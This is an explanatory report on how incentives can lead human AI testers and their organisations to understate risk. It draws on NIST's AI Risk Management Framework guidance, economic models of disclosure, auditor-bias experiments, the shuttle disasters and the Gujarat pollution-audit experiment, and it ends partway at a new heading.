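# Incentive problems in AI testing and how to audit for them

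## What AI testing is for and what NIST asks about its incentives

Organisations that build or use AI systems test them to find out whether they do what they should and what harm they could cause. Testing begins during development and continues after release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, calls all this work testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) in its guidance.

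AI testers often work for an organisation that gains from a good result. A company that wants to sell the system may pay them, set their deadlines and decide their promotions, or they may work for a buyer that has already spent money on it. Testing under these incentives can understate a system's risk even when every tester is honest, so an organisation that relies on its own tests has good reason to check the process behind them.

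NIST suggests, in one line of the Playbook that accompanies its *AI Risk Management Framework*, that organisations evaluate test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) processes "regarding incentives to identify risks and impacts". NIST does not specify how to do this.

### What the four words mean

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, distinguishes the four terms in TEVV, which people often use interchangeably. It defines evaluation, the broadest term, as determining by a documented method whether or how far a system meets a documented set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many evaluation methods.

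Suppose a software company has built an assistant that summarises patient records, and a hospital is thinking of buying it. The hospital evaluates the assistant by comparing it with two rival products against a list of the hospital's needs. The company verifies the assistant by checking it against the written specification, for example that every summary lists the patient's current medicines. Validation concerns the intended use, so the hospital has to find out whether doctors taking over a night shift can work safely from the summaries. Testing, in NIST's strict sense, is a repeatable procedure that measures something definite, such as running the assistant on 500 records with known answers and counting the wrong doses. The assistant could pass verification and fail validation if the specification left out something the night doctors need.

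As NIST points out, a complex system can meet far more situations than anyone has time to test. The findings are often probabilities, and some goals cannot be measured at all. Testers therefore have to choose which cases to run, how many to run, and what counts as a failure. In NIST's example of a bad choice, an organisation wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model at the system's core, so it learns nothing about the surrounding infrastructure. The outline presents this simply as a mistake, but such a
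 narrow test would also suit a team behind schedule. Incentives have the most room to influence testing through choices of this kind.

### Who tests, and who decides

At a company that develops AI, the product team usually tests a system first, because its engineers need to know whether it works. A safety team, if there is one, looks for harmful behaviour and dangerous abilities. Red teams attack the system to make it fail. In NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on policies and responsibilities, red teams consist of outside experts or of staff who are independent of the people working on the system. Companies do not always use the term that way, and NIST says the term is used inconsistently in AI, so a company's "red team" may not be independent. Outside evaluators, working under a contract or an agreement with the developer, sometimes run tests too.

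At a company that buys AI, procurement staff compare suppliers, the department that wants the tool tries it on its own work, and legal, security or risk staff review the purchase. These people know what the system is for but seldom how it works internally. The developer knows the model well but may have little idea what resellers and customers will do with it. NIST suggests that buyers set policies for testing other companies' AI systems thoroughly and for getting information about the systems' training data and limitations. However, testers on both sides can have an incentive to report good results, because the supplier's testers work for the seller and the department that tries out the tool is often the one that asked for it.

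The launch decision is whether to release a system, or use it inside the organisation, given the test results. NIST wants executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and notes that some organisations give a designated officer the authority and budget to manage it. It also proposes board committees for AI risk. NIST wants organisations to state in writing who is ultimately responsible for the AI's decisions and whether that person knows the system's intended uses and limitations, which a responsible executive may well not know.

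### How a risk reaches the person who decides

Surfacing a risk means finding it, recording it, and getting the record to someone with the power to act before they decide. In the hospital, a tester might notice that the assistant has doubled a dose of blood thinner. If the tester takes it for a one-off glitch and writes nothing down, nobody else learns of the risk. If the tester enters it in a spreadsheet but the medical director sees only a slide with an average accuracy of 98 per cent, the hospital has found and recorded the risk but not surfaced it. The same is true if a full report arrives the day after launch.

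The Playbook has suggestions for each step, though NIST does not group them this way. For finding problems, it suggests test procedures and red teams. For keeping a record, its chapter on measurement, *Measure*, advises organisations to document the metrics they considered but did not use, and the risks they will not measure, with a justification. For delivery, it suggests defining how staff can escalate concerns.

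Understatement occurs when dishonesty, weak effort or convenient choices make a test report show less risk than the system has. Honest error can produce the same report. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose in one summary out of a thousand, and the hospital will accept no more than one in ten thousand. A tester who checks 500 summaries has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no wrong doses (0.999 to the power of 500). With 3,000 summaries, the chance drops to about 5 per cent. If the tester sees none and declares that the assistant meets the limit, the hospital has a false pass, which is a result that clears a system an accurate test would have failed.

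The number in the report is zero whatever the tester's reason for stopping at 500 records. The hospital may have had only 500 records with known answers, and nobody realised how little they could show, which would be an honest error. Or the tester may have stopped because 3,000 records were two weeks away and the launch was on Friday.

Honest errors in testing tend to lean towards good news, because a short search is much more likely to miss a rare fault than to report a false one. Even a careful team with nothing to gain will tend to find too few faults, so the lean alone doesn't show that incentives caused it. A better sign of incentive-driven understatement is a lean that changes with the stakes, for instance if a team's misses are concentrated in products with a fixed launch date, or in the kinds of harm that would block a release. One report can hardly ever show this, so an auditor needs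 a run of them or some knowledge of how the tester chose 500.

Testing the assistant measures how often it gets a dose wrong, while auditing the testing process checks whether the hospital's testers would discover dangerous dosing errors and whether the medical director would hear of them in time. An auditor examines people, procedures and reports, and may want evidence that no benchmark contains, such as who writes the tester's performance review. If the process would have missed dangerous errors, the director can learn very little from a clean report, however good the assistant is.

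### The guidance itself

NIST divides the framework into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with numbered outcomes. For every outcome, the Playbook provides an explanation, suggested actions, questions for the organisation to answer in writing, and references.

The line about incentives appears under MEASURE 1.3, an outcome in which independent assessors, or internal experts who were not a system's front-line developers, take part in its regular assessments. The incentive check is the first of eight actions NIST suggests for this outcome, and it is one sentence long. A later action is to assess the "independence and stature" of the people who test and oversee AI, so that they have the independence and resources to do the job. Stature here means standing in the organisation, or roughly whether a tester's objections have any effect.

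A tester can have independence, stature or good incentives without having all three. A tester who reports to nobody on the product team may still hold shares that will rise on launch day. Another may have nothing to gain from silence but be too junior for anyone to listen to.

In MEASURE 2.13, NIST asks organisations to evaluate and document how effective their TEVV metrics and processes are, and warns that measurement approaches can be "oversimplified" or "gamed". The suggested actions include reviewing whether the process helps people identify and remove errors, and how well the metrics detect risks. An organisation needs to check effectiveness as well as incentives, because a team with every reason to find faults may still lack the skill. It can't infer good incentives from a good testing record either. A team under heavy pressure may have an excellent record because two stubborn people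 work there, and its testing will probably get worse when they leave.

Under GOVERN 2.1, NIST suggests policies that separate the management of development from the management of testing, prevent conflicts of interest or at least make them more visible, and counteract "confirmation bias and market incentives that may hinder AI risk management efforts". NIST reasons that testers who report through a risk function, or straight to executives, may be less prone to groupthink and the sunk-cost fallacy (carrying on with a project because of what it has already cost), and will be harder to bypass. The references for GOVERN 2.1 are mostly regulators' guidance and include no study of whether the separation works. Under GOVERN 4.1, NIST adds protection for whistleblowers and "effective challenge", a term from bank supervision for critical review by experts with the standing to get a model changed.

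NIST does not supply a method for the incentive check. The six questions under MEASURE 1.3 cover roles and responsibilities, how the organisation communicates its goals, and what outsiders can see or test. None concerns pay, promotion, deadlines, or what happened to the last person who delayed a release. The references include the Federal Reserve's guidance on bank models, an engineering standard's definition of independent verification, and a paper on mechanism design, the branch of economics about writing rules for people with their own interests. A reader could build a method from these, but would have to decide what evidence to collect, who should collect it, and what would count as failing. An organisation could write "we reviewed our incentives and found them appropriate" and claim to have followed the suggestion.

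The wording is also narrow, because it covers incentives "to identify" risks but not to report them. A company that pays its testers a bonus for every fault gives them a strong incentive to find faults. But if their manager would be worse off for reporting those faults to superiors, the manager may not pass them on. A useful check has to cover the incentives of everyone who handles a finding, up to the person who decides whether to launch.

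### Where the framework stands, and what the newer drafts add

NIST released the voluntary framework on 26 January 2023 and is revising it, but no revised text had appeared by early December 2026. The Playbook will change only after the framework does. In a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST says the White House instructed it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

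Incentives and independence are not on that list, but some of the topics discussed alongside them are. In a passage about diverse teams, NIST warns that "unstated organizational incentives" can override the benefits of such teams when senior leaders are not committed. The suggested actions under MEASURE 1.3, which open with the incentive check, also include one about a demographically diverse team. The editors will therefore probably have to revise those actions, and nobody outside the agency can yet know whether the incentive check will stay as it is.

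NIST has released new drafts on evaluation. The most relevant, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October 2026. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Neither the announcement nor the abstract mentions testers' incentives.

NIST's draft comes closest to discussing incentives when it warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The risk consultant Marks, in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026), reports that the draft applies the law to systems that developers have optimised for a particular benchmark, whose scores may then be a poor guide to performance in real use. Drawing on a career in technology risk assessment, Marks extends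 the point to organisations, which can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Before relying on a result, Marks would want to know what the testers were trying to learn, why they chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they did not test. The answers would reveal many convenient choices, but not the incentives that made them convenient.

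An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (SI) but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?* NIST therefore uses "SI" in its latest papers, including *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft it opened for comment on 24 November. "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using an SI system.

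The 2025 outline that defines the four words belongs to a separate project to develop a testing standard. In it, NIST promises guidance on "appropriate resourcing, support, and independence of the assessors" but does not mention incentives. At the end of July 2026, NIST had released only the outline. Once a full draft exists, the agency plans to submit it to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. After that, it expects to have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor.

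## How rewards and penalties change what testers find and report

Suppose the hospital's tester sees the assistant double a dose of blood thinner three days before launch. Reporting it may bring some credit, but it will also mean an argument with the product team, a weekend of extra work and perhaps a reputation for causing delays. If the tester keeps quiet, a patient may be harmed, and someone may then check the test logs and discover that the tester knew.

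A small model makes the trade-off easier to follow. A tester who has found a problem reports it if

b + qL ≥ c

Here b is the credit for reporting and c is what the tester personally loses by reporting. If the tester stays silent, q is the chance that someone later traces the silence to them and L is the penalty they then face, so their expected penalty is qL. Any unit works, as long as b, c and L share it.

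Suppose b = 2, q = 0.05, L = 100 and c = 10. The left side is 2 + 5 = 7, which is below 10, so the tester doesn't report the fault. If the hospital starts reviewing the test logs after every medication incident and q rises to 0.10, the left side becomes 2 + 10 = 12, which exceeds 10, and the tester reports it. The decision changes at q = 0.08, where the two sides are equal.

The hospital could also have raised the credit to 5, or cut the cost of reporting to 7 by giving testers a route around the product team. It could also have changed several terms at once, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. An organisation can control b and c fairly directly, but it has less control over q, which depends on whether harm ever appears and whether anyone investigates it.

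Professional risk managers complain of a low b and a high c. The introduction to the Society of Actuaries' *Incentive Compensation*, a collection of essays on how companies pay for risk management, describes "high risk and no reward for being the show stopper". One contributor, the insurance professor Etti Baranoff, asks whether BP would have rewarded a risk manager who prevented its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements, but the difficulty Baranoff raises is real. Nobody sees the disaster that a good report prevented, so even a well-meaning employer may give the report too little credit.

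### Whether to look at all

A tester chooses how hard to look for faults before deciding whether to report them. With q at 0.10, a tester who finds the dosing fault reports it, losing 10 and gaining 2, for a net loss of 8. With q at 0.05, the tester keeps quiet and expects to lose 5. The higher q gets known faults reported, but it also makes finding the fault worse for the tester, who loses 8 instead of an expected 5. A tester who never looks loses nothing if nobody punishes ignorance.

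To see what would make searching worthwhile, let k be the cost of a search, p the chance that it turns up a fault, and m the expected penalty for missing a fault that a proper search would have found. Under the stricter regime the tester searches if

p(m − 8) ≥ k

If m is zero, the left side is negative, and the tester will not search even when the search cost is zero. If the hospital holds testers responsible for careless searches, so that m = 12, and p is one half, the tester will accept a search cost of up to 2. Heavier penalties for concealment must therefore be combined with either some penalty for not searching or enough credit for findings that b exceeds c.

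Economists have studied the same problem in companies. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, as its motivating case. Coors paid for a costly environmental review and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state would never have known of the violations if Coors hadn't disclosed them, but it used that disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

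In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a company that investigates itself becomes easier to catch, because the investigation leaves records and employees who know what it found. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leak does 100 of harm and costs 60 to fix, and that the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of learning about it if the company has investigated and 25 per cent if it hasn't. With a fine of 200, a company that knows about the leak expects to pay 100 if it leaves the leak alone. That equals the harm and is more than the repair costs, so the company has the right incentive to fix it. A company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only 50, less than the cost of the repair, so it stays ignorant and the leak continues.

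The model's remedy is a higher fine for companies that did not investigate. In this example, a fine of 400 would raise the expected cost of ignorance to 100. A company that investigated avoids the higher fine even if it neither fixes nor discloses what it found. Regulators can seldom observe how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose relying on visible signs, such as how the violation came to light and what the company corrected. An employer can judge its own testers' effort more easily because it can read their logs and see which cases they ran.

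A duty to disclose can have the same effect as a penalty. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. The companies choose to learn less when the law requires them to publish whatever they learn, because they can no longer keep bad news to themselves. If disclosure is voluntary, they learn more but publish only the good news. Which rule is better for society depends on whether the extra good news is worth more than the hidden bad news.

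Companies benefit from staying silent under the voluntary rule because consumers cannot tell whether a company is hiding something or never looked. A medical director with a clean test report has much the same difficulty telling whether testers hid a problem or never looked for one. Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would clearly be best if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but regulators don't know enough to do that. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An organisation that prescribes its testers' cases in advance risks similar gaps. Both papers are theoretical, so they show that penalties for hiding bad news can backfire but not how often they do.

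### Deadlines and care

Even a tester who is willing both to look for problems and to report them has limited time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows what happens when an employer rewards one part of a job and cannot measure another. In its example, a homeowner who hires a contractor to renovate a house can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor was attentive to detail or gave good advice.

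In the model, the contractor divides attention between speed and care, and the job is worthless to the homeowner without some care. For a flat fee, the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how to divide it. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, each hour moved from care to speed earns more money and takes no more effort, so the contractor moves all of them and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the homeowner can measure speed and the contractor would respond to a reward for it.

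Testing fits this pattern closely. A manager knows whether the team finished by Friday but usually can't tell whether it searched well, since a clean result looks the same after a thorough search or a lazy one. Testers who share in a bonus for launching on time have a reason to finish the checklist rather than spend hours on an unusual combination of medicines.

Real testers will not abandon all care for a bonus. That extreme result assumes that an hour of one kind of work substitutes perfectly for an hour of the other, and that only money affects how people divide their time once a bonus is on offer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general lesson is that the harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the weaker the reward should be for the part that is easy to measure. They use this to explain why commercial building contracts, where buyers can specify and check quality, commonly include clauses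 about finishing on time, while home renovation contracts rarely do. By the same reasoning, a deadline bonus does less damage to testing if someone also measures the quality of the search, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many the testers find.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else, with strong rewards only for the first worker. For example, a project manager could get a bonus for meeting the deadline while the testers get a salary. This is an economic argument for NIST's suggestion to separate the management of development from the management of testing. But a project manager with a large bonus at stake may pressure the testers, making it harder for them to report problems.

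An employer can encourage neglected work by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. If the employer cannot measure how carefully testers work, only the second method is available. Excluding testers from the launch bonus may therefore do more good than adding a bonus for care.

### Bias without bad intent

The reporting model begins with a tester who knows there is a problem, but test results often need interpretation before anyone knows that. For example, if a summary leaves out a medicine that the patient stopped taking last week, the tester has to judge whether that is a dangerous omission or sensible brevity. People tend to accept evidence for a conclusion they would like to reach and to look for holes in evidence against it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A tester who sincerely decides that the omission is harmless has nothing to report and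 so never weighs b, q, L and c.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five difficult accounting cases. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others.

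The gap is modest, and a related difference in how favourably the auditors valued items in the accounts was not statistically significant. But nobody's income depended on the answers, and the auditors had reason to watch for bias. The consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed in a scandal. Auditors who could lose a real client might show a larger bias, but this experiment didn't test that.

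Two further experiments, with members of the public, tested whether people know when they are biased. Participants in groups of four played the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and they earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's figure. The experts had valued the company at $14 million. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

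Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' incentives, offering some a flat fee, some a share of their side's result, and some the prospect of future business. The agents' private estimates did not differ significantly between these groups, but with only 56 agents in total, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the last experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and those on opposite sides still disagreed by more than $5 million. So a salaried tester with no launch bonus may still see a system as the product team does, especially after months of helping the team succeed.

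If testers don't notice their own bias, heavier penalties will not remove it. Moore and colleagues add that penalties are distant and uncertain, while the wish to please a nearby client is immediate. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the gradual process by which professionals become compromised without realising it. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the US Securities and Exchange Commission to forget about training and stronger sanctions and to eliminate the conflicts of interest. The experiments support their doubts about sanctions better than their proposed remedy. Even agents who never met the person they represented leaned towards that side, so an organisation would have to change whom testers think they are working for, as well as how it pays them.

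### How warning signs become normal

Groups can also convince themselves that a problem doesn't exist. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close group put harmony ahead of getting the answer right. According to an article in Astronomy magazine, the symptoms he described include overconfidence, self-censorship and stereotyping of outsiders, and social scientists found several of them in the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

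In the hours before the space shuttle Challenger launched on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its rocket boosters, warned that cold could affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They advised against launching below 53°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The shuttle lifted off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. The engineers who objected worked for an outside contractor, which fits Janis's account of how groups treat outsiders.

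In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation that began years before that night. Vaughan found from the records that NASA had followed its own procedures throughout, though she had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. NASA had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as an ordinary feature of flight, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

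Vaughan's *System Effects* describes the confusing evidence shuttle engineers had about damage. After a flight with damage, the next might have little or none, so the engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual conditions that they did not expect it again. Other damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was tolerable.

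Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every launch had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the programme would still have had about a 38 per cent chance of getting through all 24 (0.96^24). An AI team can also read too much into a run of releases without complaints. If its assistant sometimes omits an allergy and nobody complains, the team may move the omission to a list of known issues, where the next tester sees it and doesn't raise it.

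Incentives still mattered in Vaughan's account, but they worked by influencing which problems people treated as serious. NASA's annual funding from Congress depended partly on keeping to its schedule. The agency stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but it did not make time to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. NASA's internal safety staff, who relied on the agency for their money and authority, could not run their own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions.

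The pattern recurred in 2003, when falling foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia and another seven people died. NASA had known about foam strikes for years, and a few days after the accident the shuttle programme's manager still doubted that foam was the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." Two disasters cannot show how often getting used to a warning sign leads to harm, since NASA must also have accepted many oddities that never hurt anyone. But they suggest that to find normalisation, an auditor has to follow one kind of fault through several years of decisions and check whether the limit on what was acceptable changed. The minutes of the final launch meeting may reveal groupthink, but they are not enough to show that gradual change.

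### Paying for findings

If testers stay silent about faults, one remedy is to pay them for every fault they report. Raising b above c makes both searching and reporting worthwhile, but the tester then also gains from reporting things that hardly matter.

Software companies know this well because they can easily count bug reports. In a 1999 article in Software Testing & Quality Engineering, the testing consultant Cem Kaner argued against judging testers by these counts. On one project whose managers were too eager to ship, Kaner assigned a talented tester to look only for faults serious enough to block the release. That tester filed as few as four reports a month, while the other eleven filed perhaps 25 to 150 each. The group delayed the release for six months by finding at least one such fault every week. Most weeks this tester found one of them, often the only one, yet would have ranked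 last for a bonus based on report counts.

Kaner expected testers under such a scheme to file minor and duplicate bugs, choose quick tests over difficult ones, and stop helping colleagues. Programmers would start to wonder whether each report was real or just padding. In an engineer's example from Microsoft's *Larry's rules of software engineering 2*, a tester turns one badly made dialogue box into two reports, one for a spelling mistake and one for a misaligned field. The extra report does little harm, but the loss of trust is more serious, because a programmer who has learned to discount a tester's reports may also discount the one about blood thinner.

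Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that discover, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared those disclosures with the violations that the EPA uncovered through ordinary enforcement. Reporting or record-keeping failures made up 91.5 per cent of the self-disclosed violations and 17 per cent of those the EPA uncovered. In one batch of 600 violations that the agency publicised, 511 concerned a telephone company's failure to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

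The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of the reward. The EPA excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, so companies could not have used the programme for their worst problems. Three large cases also accounted for 1,493 of the roughly 3,400 violations. Even so, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the self-disclosed violations also carried smaller proposed fines, before any discount. The EPA could learn very little from the number of disclosures about how much harm the programme had prevented.

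Penalties can also cause a flood of reports. US banks must report suspicious transactions, and face fines for missing money laundering but none for reporting an innocent customer. In the model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006), a bank that fears a large enough fine reports everything, which helps investigators no more than reporting nothing.

Suppose a tester sees 1,000 odd outputs, of which 10 are dangerous, and classifies each one correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the tester reports only those that look dangerous, there will be 108 reports, of which 9 are real, or one in 12. A tester who is terrified of missing something will report all 1,000. This catches the one dangerous output that would otherwise be missed, but only one report in 100 is real, and the medical director loses the benefit of the tester's judgment.

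Takáts points out that as US fines rose, banks filed more reports while prosecutions for money laundering fell, though other changes could have contributed to this. Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. An inspector can ask how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case only gives the bank a reason to miss fewer. That may explain the difference, and it favours reviewing how testers work over punishing them for individual misses.

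Takáts recommends lower fines together with a small fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of false alarms. Applying this to testers would be risky, because a charge for each false alarm raises c and could lead them to withhold reports again. Kaner's slower alternative is to read the reports, talk to the people who use them, and judge each tester's work as a whole.

### When pride, reputation and liability are enough

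The model can include motives that many testers would say they don't calculate. Pride in finding faults adds to b, while concern for their reputation among colleagues and fear of lawsuits over hidden dangers add to L. In the first example, pride worth an extra 3 would bring the left side to 10, and the tester would report the fault without any change in policy.

According to the model, such motives suffice when a fault is obvious, its effects would soon appear, and reporting it is a small burden. If the assistant fails on every tenth record, doctors will notice on the first night and ask who tested it. With q at 0.9, even a mild penalty of 10 is enough, because 2 + 9 exceeds 10. But if the assistant gives a wrong dose in one summary out of a thousand, nobody may ever connect the harm to the summary, because the patient was already ill. If q is 0.01, a penalty of 100 adds only 1 to the left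 side, and the other 7 would have to come from pride. A hospital therefore has to rely most on the tester's conscience for rare, hard-to-trace faults, which are also the ones for which it most needs a careful tester.

Another weakness of reputation is that it belongs mainly to the firm. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) recall that Arthur Andersen, who founded the accounting firm of that name, once refused a client's request "for all the money in the city of Chicago". Over the years, the firm's standards group lost influence to its salesmen, and new recruits learned that they were their clients' business partners. The firm's reputation was very valuable, but an individual who won a client benefited immediately, while any damage to that reputation came later and affected everyone at the firm. Outside evaluators who depend on a few AI developers for work can face a similar temptation.

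Liability works best when learning about a danger does not make a company easier to catch. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that earlier economic work found ordinary strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, to be efficient under this condition. The company pays whether or not it knew about the danger, so it has good reason to find out. The condition fails if test logs can become evidence in court. A company's lawyers may then prefer that testers write less down or not run the test at all. Damages also come out of the company's funds, so the tester's own L can be close to zero even when the company's L is large, unless managers pass some of the company's concern about damages on to testers.

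## What experiments and records from other industries show

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested whether better incentives lead working pollution auditors to report more honestly. The researchers ran it with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

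### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996. An audit firm visits each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

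Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices factories paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

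The experiment covered all 473 factories that appeared to need these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories in each region, 233 in total, to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old rules as a control group.

Under the new rules, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, so the factory could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew there would be back-checks but not where. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of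 the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the control factories to see how auditors behaved under the old rules. Nobody warned the auditors, and the results affected neither their pay nor their standing with the regulator.

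The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At the control factories, auditors reported 93 per cent of readings as within the limit and 73 per cent as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks put only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

The back-checks showed no cluster just below the limit, which rules out two innocent explanations for the one in the auditors' reports. If factories had spent only as much on pollution control as they needed to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most factories could just meet, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. An auditor who skipped the measurement could apparently write down a number slightly under the limit without attracting attention, even when the true figure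 was far lower.

Across all pollutants, the back-checks found about 56 per cent of the control group's readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 85 per cent. Duflo and colleagues conclude that 29 per cent of readings were false passes. This figure is actually the share of false passes minus the share of false alarms, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. The new rules reduced the gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

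About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty control factories enlarged the difference. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

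The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions. They probably did so because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10 per cent of the time when it found a factory slightly over a limit, but more than 70 per cent of the time when it found one at more than ten times the limit. More accurate audits changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

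### The same auditors under two sets of rules

The researchers chose the factories at random, but audit firms volunteered to work under the new rules. The more honest firms might have been more likely to volunteer, in which case the improvement would reflect which firms did the audits rather than the effect of the rules.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The comparison across all firms gave a similar figure, 15 points. A firm that could measure pollution properly at one factory could presumably have done so at another, so lack of skill does not explain the false reports. Lack of money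 does not explain them either, since a firm could have spent its extra income on better work everywhere.

This comparison uses only what the auditors reported. When the researchers compared the same firms' reports with the back-checks, they estimated that the new rules had cut underreporting by about half. That sample was small, though, and the result could be due to chance.

### Which part of the package worked

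In the reporting model, random assignment and the central pool lowered c, the cost of reporting, because an honest auditor no longer lost a client. Back-checks raised q, the chance of discovery. The accuracy bonus raised b, the reward for an honest report. Every factory in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment measured only the combined effect.

The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers doubted that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee without doing better work. Without random assignment, factories would keep hiring lenient auditors, who would have little reason to change. If the fee stayed at its old level, a randomly chosen auditor might still be unable to afford the measurements.

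The accuracy bonus probably helped. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the control group, when the bonus began. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all the auditors in the scheme at once, so they cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time.

They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

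In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) later issued national rules that require random assignment but leave the audit fee to separate guidelines. One clause still refers to audits carried out "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the project's owner. If owners end up choosing auditors or bargaining over fees, the national scheme will lack parts of the package that the experiment tested.

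### Banks that estimate their own risk

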